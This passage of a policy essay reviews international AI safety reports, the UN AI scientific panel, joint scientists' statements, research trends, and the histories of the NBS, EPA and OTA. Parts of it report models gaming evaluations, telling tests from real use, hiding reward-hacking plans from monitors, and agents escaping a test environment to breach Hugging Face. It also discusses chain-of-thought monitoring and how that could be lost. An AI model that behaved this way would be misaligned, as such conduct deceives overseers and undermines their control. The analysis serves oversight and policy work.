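| Length | Nearly 300 pages | 220 pages |
| Scope | Also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities |
| Next summit | Paris | New Delhi |

The evidence on biological weapons became more concrete. In 2025 several companies, including Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. These decisions show that developers took the danger seriously enough to accept some drawbacks. They are weaker evidence of what the models could do, because a company that cannot rule something out may lack a good test for it.

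Testing became less reliable. The first International AI Safety Report had already warned that assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. By the second edition, models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. More realistic tests would have done much to solve the problem of differing conditions, but they help less with models that recognize tests, because a model may still detect some small sign that it is being tested.

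Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, the same number that METR compared that December. They noted that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

The International AI Safety Report described capabilities more cautiously than its press release did. The report said that AI agents could now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The press release said that systems could complete some tasks of "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, because a model will sometimes finish a task that is far too long for it to finish reliably. But someone who read only the press release would have come away with a much stronger impression of what AI systems could do.

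### Why two updates appeared in between

The first Key Update came out in October 2025. Bengio wrote in its foreword that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, and that significant changes sometimes happened within weeks (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). New training techniques had let models reason step by step and work for longer without supervision. The update covered what this meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and people's ability to oversee AI systems.

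A second update followed on 25 November 2025. It covered technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025). The updates largely answered the complaint that the report was too slow, at least for 2025. A government may have to decide on a testing budget or a bill before the next annual report.

Bengio and his team do not seem to have published another update or edition since February 2026. The February edition was still the one presented at Daystar University in Kenya in September, according to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. It lacked the most important new evidence on loss of control, which came five months after its publication, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An update that autumn would have been a good test of whether the faster schedule had become routine.

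### What a government's backing means

The United States is missing from the second edition's list of nominating countries. Bengio confirmed at the time that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to something in the text or declined as part of a wider withdrawal from international commitments. The administration had also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January.

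The first edition was backed by 33 countries and intergovernmental organizations, a total also given by Ali (2025) in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. The second was backed by 32. The net loss of one country is consistent with the United States being the only government to leave. The report's phrase "more than 30 countries and international organisations" includes only 29 countries.

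A government backs the report by nominating an adviser, who gives only technical feedback. According to the report's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of its supporting governments. The 29 governments have therefore not endorsed any particular finding, and the American refusal to back the report is poor evidence that American officials thought the findings were wrong. The earlier American backing is also poor evidence of Trump's policy, since nearly all the work on the first edition took place under Biden.

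The US government's absence did little harm to the quality of the science, because researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and other American universities helped write the second edition and the leading American developers reviewed it. The absence matters more for how people use the report. A Commerce Department official who cites it now has to rely on a document that the administration refused to sign, and can't defend a finding by pointing out that the department's own nominee reviewed it.

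### How much influence it has had

Each full edition came out shortly before a summit, and neither summit made much use of it. The signatories in Paris largely set aside severe risk, although they had just received the longest official review of it so far.

The Indian summit is a more telling case because the host government had praised the relevant ideas. In a foreword to the second edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, singled out practical approaches including dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, which are promises to add a particular safeguard if a model gains a particular ability. Later that month, the New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary measures led by industry and left the thresholds out. Bengio had told Transformer that he didn't expect treaties from the meeting but that such events help countries coordinate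 informally. That may have happened in New Delhi, but informal coordination leaves little evidence to check.

It is also hard to show that the report shaped a law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 five months before the first full edition, and the later state laws turned company promises into legal duties. The report was describing a legal trend that had started without it. It may still have helped supporters of such laws, because a legislator can cite a review with advisers from 29 countries more comfortably than material from a campaign group.

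Some governments have adopted the report as a reference. The Australian Department of Industry has a page for it that names the country's nominee, Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency. Australian nonprofits also contributed. The report helps officials who need to understand the subject quickly, and it gives a few people in each country a reason to want another edition. By Patashnik's standard their investment is small, far below what an auditor or a testing institute has at stake.

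### Cautious wording and a disputed scope

When so many people review a text, its writers are tempted to avoid firm statements. The second edition says AI progress until 2030 might slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Almost any outcome would fit that range, so it gives ministers little to plan with. The writers can fairly reply that the evidence doesn't support anything narrower, and since governments cannot veto the text, the caution is at least their own. They also used new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to add more specific scenarios and forecasts.

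*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* makes the deeper objection that the first edition concentrated on technical ways of reducing risk. The argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of a whole system of machines, people and rules. On this view, reliability does not guarantee safety, because a component that works exactly as designed can still cause an accident if people use it in the wrong setting. Testing the component alone will not reveal that danger.

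The Hugging Face breach gives this objection some support, since OpenAI's monitoring and network controls failed along with its model. The second edition partly answers it. About a dozen of its roughly fifty pages on managing risk deal with technical safeguards and monitoring, and the rest cover subjects such as institutional problems, management practices and society's ability to cope when safeguards fail.

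Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the report's scope in 2026 by dropping bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. UK AISI had also excluded bias a year earlier, in its move from safety to security. The 2026 report doesn't fit that pattern very well, because it has separate sections on loss of control, the labour market and risks to human autonomy, none of which is mainly a national security subject. Elizabeth Seger, who had criticized UK AISI for leaving out bias, was one of the report's writers.

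Bengio explained the change by saying that a rigorous review is most useful where uncertainty is greatest and that the UN was setting up a scientific panel that could cover the broader subjects.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Each year they must produce a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They may add thematic briefs on subjects they choose, but military AI is outside their mandate. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel's reports and briefs may not prescribe policy.

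The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but the United States opposed the panel six months later. It forced a recorded vote on the appointment of the members and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Two Americans are nevertheless among the members, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

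In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. The report's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It covers seven domains, from AI science to human rights, in 59 pages by the count in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*. That is about eight pages per domain, which is little space for the subjects that Bengio's other report had just dropped. However, the members had been in office for less than five months, and the panel's next annual report is due in May 2027.

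The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded quickly to the Hugging Face breach, publishing its first thematic brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) says researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

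*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticizes that emphasis, arguing that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a problem of model alignment and so pushed legal liability aside. If the problem was careless testing, the remedy is lawsuits like California's rather than research into better training methods. The criticism is a little one-sided, because the panel did say the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, though it described the training problem as graver. Both explanations can be correct, since the agents would have needed both a reason to leave their test environment and a way out.

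Tucker and colleagues also call the panel opaque. In February, Britain's representative had asked the members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Ahmed reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026). The General Assembly's terms require members to disclose conflicts of interest, but do not require the disclosures to be public.

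The two bodies overlap most on frontier risks. Bengio's team narrowed its report to complement the panel, but the UN's *FAQ* says the panel fills a gap that "no existing body currently addresses" and doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report. Some duplication is useful. The panel's scientists would still have a mandate from nearly every government to study these risks if Britain closed the report's secretariat, and Bengio's writers could still publish without diplomatic approval if the panel became deadlocked.

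The panel has the firmer legal basis, but not much money. Its secretariat must rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review in 2027, and Trump may be no friendlier by then. He told the Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*.

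Both bodies also depend heavily on Bengio, who chairs one and co-chairs the other. If he lost the confidence of governments or stepped down, both would need a new leader at the same time. A future edition under a different chair would be better evidence that the report can continue without its founders than another edition under him.

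## What scientists agreed on and the research that followed

Bengio signed four other joint texts on AI safety between April 2025 and September 2026, with co-signatories ranging from Chinese academics to the chief scientist of OpenAI. Two of the texts deal mainly with what researchers and developers should study and measure. In the other two, the signatories asked governments to impose binding rules on developers, and by September 2026 senior people at AI companies were asking for limits on how fast their own field may advance.

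### The Singapore Consensus

Two months after the Paris summit, Singapore's government invited researchers to work out which technical problems in AI safety most needed attention. More than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out what they agreed on.

Two of the eight people on the planning committee, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Other Chinese participants came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and state-backed laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing, but none came from a large Chinese AI company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each had at least one participant, as did the British, Japanese and Korean testing institutes and the EU AI Office. No participant listed a US federal agency as an employer, and the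 only American public official among them worked for New York City.

The committee based its first draft on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and NIST. Participants commented in writing and at the meeting, and the writers revised the draft over several rounds to find points of broad agreement. The published account mentions no vote, and contributors spoke only for themselves.

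The participants also made agreement easier by leaving out policy. They did not try to settle how likely people are to lose control of AI, and repeated the finding that experts disagree widely on this. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can still want better tests. The participants especially looked for work that rivals could share with little disadvantage to themselves, and compared this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging aviation safety information.

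The agenda has three areas, and each contains problems that nobody had solved.

- **Risk assessment.** A developer doesn't want outside testers to copy its model, and testers don't want the developer to learn their questions. Researchers would like a double-blind arrangement, in which testers can examine the model without direct access to its weights and the developer can't see which tests they run. The methods exist in principle. Someone still has to build the systems and decide how much access each kind of test needs.
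- **Building trustworthy systems.** In one documented case, a model found flaws in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them. The open problem is how to correct a model without teaching it concealment.
- **Control after deployment.** People may need to supervise systems more capable than they are. One proposal is to let two capable systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, but it may fail once the systems are far beyond human ability. Some researchers are trying to estimate how often such arrangements would fail.

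Singapore repeated the exercise on 18 and 19 May 2026, this time with people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, which fills the largest gap of 2025. Again, no contributor listed a US federal agency as an employer. The contributors made societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures and misuse, a separate fourth area because a year of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

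The scientists also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. That is awkward for a research agenda, because it means more research would not have stopped those incidents. They concluded that developers also needed stronger incentives and accountability, which were outside the agenda's scope.

### The Shanghai statement and its successor

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of Western and Chinese scientists that began in 2023. Their participants have been willing to discuss policy from the start. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed banning the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

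They met again in Shanghai on 22 to 25 July 2025. About thirty people signed the resulting statement, according to the organizers' website, IDAIS. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Bengio. The signatories made three requests:

- governments should require developers to run rigorous safety evaluations and to monitor advanced models before and after release
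- countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards
- researchers should work on systems that are safe by design

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future. The scientists in Shanghai wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organization whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so it is not a neutral judge of the statement's importance.

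At the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue ended, Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before. For the first time, one of the conference's main sessions dealt explicitly with safety, and five more companies joined the 17 that had signed a Chinese set of voluntary safety commitments. The signatories' public descriptions of their practices remained generic. Holding a forum takes little effort, but these figures suggest that the 2025 retreat happened mainly in Washington and at the international summits, with little similar change in China.

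The next dialogue, held in London in 2026, had a narrower subject. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories asked states to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They expected people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and mentioned loss of control among the challenges further ahead. The British and American governments had given their testing institutes a similar list of subjects in 2025. Scientists who did not answer to ministers had moved in the same direction, which is a reason to think that changes in the models explain part of the institutes' turn towards security. The decision to place loss of control further ahead looked mistaken after OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026.

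### Reading a model's reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), the most technical of the four texts, also appeared in July 2025. It has 41 authors, including eleven from Google DeepMind, six each from OpenAI and UK AISI, and five from Anthropic. None gave a Chinese affiliation. The paper is about the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. A second system can read this text and flag signs of bad intent, and models that cheat on a task have often written in their reasoning that they were doing so.

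"Chain of Thought Monitorability" argued that monitoring a model's written reasoning might work on dangerous tasks because of how language models are built. In the standard design, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers each time the model writes a piece of text, and it can return to an earlier layer only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written reasoning. Planning a sophisticated attack probably takes many such steps, so a model that wanted to hide its plan would find it hard to plan without writing.

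Developers could lose this advantage in several ways. Heavy training on results alone may let the reasoning drift away from readable language. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reassuring text that no longer reflects how it reaches its decisions. New designs may let models reason at length internally, without producing any text to read. Korbak and colleagues also warn that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence of safety on tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

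They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. For instance, if monitoring gets harder during training, a developer might return to an earlier version. They didn't ask governments for anything. Some of the measuring started quickly, and by October 2025 *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had proposed easy-to-run tests of how legible a model's chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it includes.

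### The paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September 2026, contains the strongest demands of the four. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. None listed a Chinese institution as an affiliation.

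An intelligence explosion, as the scientists use the term, would compress years of AI progress into months or less. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their reasoning and demands. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. AI systems that could do the same work could run in many copies at once, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers, and would help build more capable successors. The scientists worry that society could not adapt in time, that people could lose oversight of the research, and that one company or state could turn a small lead into a decisive one. They accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, or diminishing returns might prevent such an explosion.

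The scholars want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on how much research AI systems do, the pace of progress and which important research decisions involve AI. They also propose limiting how fast capabilities grow and monitoring high-stakes experiments, with the ability to interrupt them. Developers that fail safety standards might have to reduce or pause their work, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*.

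Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a reason for some caution about the most extreme scenarios. He studied the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months, so infinitely many generations would fit into two years and growth would become infinite. But if training and testing a successor always takes at least a month, then after 22.5 months each new generation would take one month. Progress would be extremely fast but never infinite.

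Ord concludes that infinite growth is harder to reach than recent models suggest, because the generation time would have to approach zero rapidly. This doesn't refute Chan and colleagues, because years of progress in a few months would meet their definition even if growth never became infinite. Ord also finds a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

| Text | People behind it | Main claim | Main request |
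|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Over 100 participants, including staff of American developers and Chinese academics | Safety science does not yet cover all the risks | More research, shared where possible |
| Shanghai statement, 2025 | About 30 signatories, many of them Chinese | Some current systems already undermine control | Mandatory testing and international red lines |
| Reasoning paper, 2025 | 41 authors, mostly from Western AI companies, UK AISI and nonprofits | Written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour, but this may not last | Developers measure and publish it, and weigh it in decisions |
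| Intelligence explosion paper, 2026 | 22 authors, including senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Automated research could compress years of progress into months | Resident auditors, mandatory reports, limits on pace |

Americans and Chinese agreed most widely on statements that didn't require anyone to give anything up. Support for the calls to restrict development is split. The Shanghai signatories include a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, but the only current employee of a leading American developer appears to be one Anthropic researcher. Senior figures from American companies signed one of these calls in September 2026, without Chinese counterparts. A government that fears losing a race could reasonably want senior figures from both countries' companies to support the same limits, and none of these texts had achieved that by the end of 2026.

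### What a signature proves and what a budget proves

A signature proves that a person was willing to hold a view publicly on a certain date. It is better evidence when the view goes against the signer's interests. A professor who signs a call for more research in her own field gives up nothing, while Pachocki and Clark asked governments for the power to interrupt work at the companies that employ them. The four lists of names are also not fully independent evidence, because they overlap. Bengio is on all of them, and Hinton signed in Shanghai, endorsed the reasoning paper and co-wrote the one on an intelligence explosion.

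Above all, a scientist's signature doesn't bind their employer. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to protect their ability to read a model's reasoning. OpenAI later reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, and released the model anyway. By reporting this, the company did roughly what the paper had asked for. It may also have weighed the loss and judged it acceptable, which the paper allows. Still, the safeguard weakened within fourteen months of the paper's warning that it could.

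In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, UK AISI announced the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. The fund started with about £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies, including Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic. By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors, and had selected 60 projects. That is at most £450,000 per project on average, enough for a few researchers for a year or two.

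The Alignment Project is good evidence against collapse because the British government asked others to pay for alignment research when the subject had the least political support. It does not show that the money was enough. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that investment in capabilities continued to outpace work on safety, and that AI investment that year was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. Developers also supplied part of the money, so the fund is less independent of them than UK AISI's own budget.

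There is less to report from the United States. The 2025 Action Plan recommended a military programme on interpretability and control, but the programme cannot hire anyone until an agency funds it.

### Whether the research continued

The number of researchers seems to have grown. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, a writer on AI safety, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice his estimate for 2022. He listed organizations and estimated the relevant staff at each. This method is poor at counting university researchers, because many of them work on safety only part of the time. His estimates also don't show how the number changed during the retreat, because most of the growth may have come before 2025. Counting papers with "safety" in the title would be less reliable, because researchers may now describe the same work as security.

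In the summer of 2025, rivals Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, each using its own tests, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company published unflattering findings about its rival and let the rival do the same. The models had already been released, so the tests could not affect that decision, and neither company was obliged to repeat them.

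In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers, AI agents that do research, had mitigated ten alignment failures. If such work holds up, safety research might keep pace with capabilities without a matching rise in human staff. But mitigating known failures is probably the part of alignment research that suits agents best, because they can measure whether they are reducing the failure, which they can't do for a concealed goal that nobody has noticed. The Singapore participants had raised a related concern in May, that people may struggle to check the oversight when developers use AI to oversee AI.

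### More outside testing and less work on models' insides

The strongest argument that research went backwards concerns verification. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, agree that outside testing grew, and say that UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and the nonprofit FAR.AI gained more access to models before release. They object that these testers mostly observe what a model does. A model that hides a goal during tests leaves the same record as one that never had the goal, so more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart.

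Separating them would require evidence from inside the model, which interpretability research might supply. Seth and Sankarapu write that the largest developers other than Anthropic gave ambitious interpretability work a lower priority, basing this mainly on changes at Google DeepMind. They also compared 21 laws, guidelines and other texts with the access that outside testers usually get. That access did not fully match the claims in any of the seven cases they examined most closely.

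"Retreat" may be too strong for what happened at Google DeepMind. Seth and Sankarapu cite findings that one of the ambitious methods did worse on practical tasks than linear probes, simple statistical tests of a model's internal signals. Dropping a method because a simpler one works better is progress, and linear probes are among the tools Seth and Sankarapu want testers to use. They call the trend they identify a qualitative judgment, and they overstate the change in California, since SB 53 did not drop civil penalties altogether.

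Their logical point holds despite these objections, and they cite an experiment that shows what inside access could add. Linear probes caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is impressive, but people would still need to check the flagged answers. If 1,000 answers in a million were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 950 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones.

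Outside testers could not routinely run such a check in 2026, because it requires access to a model's internal signals, which developers seldom grant. The double-blind infrastructure that Song and colleagues described in 2025 could let testers run it without taking possession of the model. The scientists still listed secure infrastructure for outside testers as a research priority when they returned to Singapore a year later.

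## How technical agencies survived earlier political retrenchment

Secure access to models is useful only if someone still employs the testers. The British and American testing institutes are barely three years old, but governments have been opening and closing technical agencies for much longer. Political scientists have counted how many last, and historians have studied in detail a few that came under attack.

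### How often agencies close

Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that of 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that most agencies created from 1946 onwards no longer existed by the end of 1997. Both findings hold up, but some of the figures associated with them need correcting.

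Kaufman found that 27 of his 175 agencies, or 15%, closed between 1923 and 1973. Lewis divides the same 27 by 421, a total that seems to include agencies founded after 1923 that were still open in 1973. Those agencies could not have been among the closures, so 175 is the better base. Lewis reports a closure rate of 62% in his own study, but his counts of 251 closures among 426 agencies give 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

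The two results differ mainly because Kaufman and Lewis counted different agencies. Kaufman's method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it left out the short-lived ones. He also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Lewis followed each agency from its creation, though he excluded advisory and research bodies.

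Whether an agency survived also depends on the definition of closure. Lewis counts an agency as closed if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change, even if its staff stay on. Lewis does not count a change of name alone, or a move intact into a larger agency. By this definition, the American institute survived its renaming in 2025. The British institute is harder to classify because its name, remit and location have all changed, but it moved intact.

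In Kaufman's data, 148 of 175 agencies survived fifty years, which implies a closure risk of about 0.3% a year. Lewis recorded 251 closures over 6,477 agency-years (one agency for one year), or about 3.9% a year. An agency would have a 97% chance of lasting ten years at Kaufman's rate and a 67% chance at Lewis's.

Even at Lewis's higher rate, an agency has a 92% chance of surviving any two years, and some survive with little support. The survival of UK AISI and CAISI through 2025 and 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of institutionalization than it may seem.

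### What raises the risk

Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of closure is about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk about doubles when one party holds both Congress and the White House, because the agency's defenders then control neither. Agencies created by statute are about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

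The worst case is a complete reversal, in which one party controlled everything when the agency began and the other party controls everything now. Lewis estimates that this raises the risk by 236%, to 3.4 times the ordinary level. His published coefficients seem to imply about 4.9 times, because effects in this kind of model multiply (e^(−0.14 + 0.41 + 0.56 + 0.75) ≈ 4.9).

The American institute met several of these conditions in 2025. Biden's officials had created it without a statute, and Trump took office with his party in control of Congress. It escaped the complete reversal only because Republicans already held the House in 2023. Even if its risk of termination was three times Lewis's average, or nearly 12% a year, it would have had about a 78% chance of lasting two years. The risk should fall in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress and the government becomes divided.

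CAISI's greatest risk of closure may still be ahead. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned enough about it to judge it. In their data on American agencies, that risk peaks about five years after an agency is created and then declines. CAISI will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

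There is less evidence from Britain. O'Leary (2015) studied the government's October 2010 plan to abolish or merge many public bodies, and found that advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types to be on the list. Age also mattered, but political turnover had no significant effect. The study covers only this one plan, and UK AISI, as part of a department, has never been a separate body of the kind it examined.

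### The Bureau of Standards and the battery salts, 1953

The National Bureau of Standards was the predecessor of NIST, which houses CAISI. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, began selling AD-X2, a packet of sodium and magnesium salts that he said would revive failing car batteries. The bureau had tested such additives since the 1920s and thought them worthless. It tested AD-X2 repeatedly and found no effect.

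Ritchie took his case to Washington. According to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024), 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau about the product by early 1952. In February 1953 the Post Office barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary, had chaired a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Weeks got the order suspended, and in late March one of his assistants asked the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign.

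The historian Martin (2025) describes a quick, well-organized response. Scientific societies protested, well-placed scientists lobbied Weeks privately, and scores of the bureau's technical staff threatened to leave. On 17 April Weeks let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the bureau. In October the Academy vindicated both the tests and the bureau's conduct, and Astin remained director until 1969.

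Scientists had protected the bureau's independence, but the government didn't act on its findings. At about the time of the Academy's report, the Post Office dropped its order against Ritchie, citing a Senate committee's view that the product's value was still an open question. Senators had asked why so many experienced businessmen would keep buying something useless, and Astin could only reply that answering this would take market research, which was not the bureau's job. An AI testing institute could likewise keep its staff and reputation but have its warnings ignored.

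The bureau shrank mainly because it lost its weapons work, not because of the battery affair. According to NIST's *The Crucial Decade*, the Korean War was a greater threat to the bureau's purpose than the affair was. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* reports that the military supplied 80% of the bureau's budget in fiscal year 1952, while money for basic measurement work was falling. The Academy's reviewers recommended moving the weapons work to the Defense Department. Four divisions with about 2,000 people moved to the Army and Navy in September 1953, and by the end of 1954 the bureau's staff had fallen from almost 4,600 to 2,800.

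The 39% fall brought the bureau closer to its original purpose, even though it would look like decline on almost any measure of staff or money. The bureau had come closest to conversion when its total budget was large, because other agencies were paying for work they wanted. CAISI could face similar pressure if security agencies become its main customers.

The bureau took years to rebuild. Congress was slow to replace the military money, and until 1956 it did not let the bureau keep the fees it charged for calibrating instruments. The Soviet Sputnik satellites of 1957 eventually led to larger appropriations. The bureau's staff helped it through this period. In a survey during 1953 and 1954, most of the professional staff compared the bureau favourably with the best universities and industrial laboratories, and staff generally identified strongly with it, which Selznick considered the mark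 of an institution.

NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome* compares the AD-X2 affair with another dispute over product tests and finds that both began after the bureau published results for the general public. Publishing may expose a testing body to attack, but outsiders can defend its work only if they know about it, and the bureau needed many defenders in 1953.

### The Environmental Protection Agency, 1981 to 1983

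Anne Gorsuch took over the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May 1981, under a president elected on a promise of less regulation. She considered the agency grossly overstaffed and asked for a 28% budget cut, from $1,355 million to $975 million, but resisted the larger cut that the White House budget office wanted. Wisman (1985), in *EPA History (1970-1985)*, says the agency lost 4,365 employees, nearly all through attrition, and that the remaining staff were thoroughly demoralized.

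A speaker in Resources' *The EPA Today and Yesterday* said the EPA lost almost 20% of its staff. The two figures agree only if the agency had employed about 22,000 people, so they probably cover different periods or kinds of employee. The EPA's operating budget fell by 27% between 1980 and 1983, according to Rockefeller Institute's *Rebuilding Federal Environmental Protections*. Enforcement weakened too. GAO's *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982) examined 43 cases that the EPA had referred to the Justice Department and then withdrawn. The EPA said it was streamlining its referrals.

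Gorsuch could slow the EPA down but not cancel its legal duties. Congress had passed the Superfund law in December 1980, after thousands of barrels of chemical waste leaked at sites such as Love Canal in New York State. The law required a list of the worst abandoned sites, and the agency produced it a year and a half late. Critics said the agency let some companies settle for less than the clean-up cost. House subcommittees then demanded enforcement files on 160 sites. The White House told Gorsuch to withhold them, the House held her in contempt, and she resigned in March 1983.

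William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first administrator, returned to run it. The recovery is less well documented than the cuts. A chart by EDGI (2017), a group that monitors environmental agencies, shows that staff numbers rose after the early reduction and then levelled off. The agency survived, but an office that loses two years of enforcement cannot make up all of it later.

President Nixon assembled the EPA from 15 existing units in 1970 by executive action, without a founding statute. It survived largely because Congress had given it duties with deadlines, which made delay easy to see and gave committees a reason to ask for documents. By contrast, the legal mandate for the agency's noise control programme expired in 1979, and Congress passed no new one. Wisman reports that the agency gradually wound the programme down in 1981 and 1982 without objection from the White House.

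### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1995

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies, so that members would not have to rely on the executive branch for technical advice. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the office by ending its funding, but did not repeal the law that established it.

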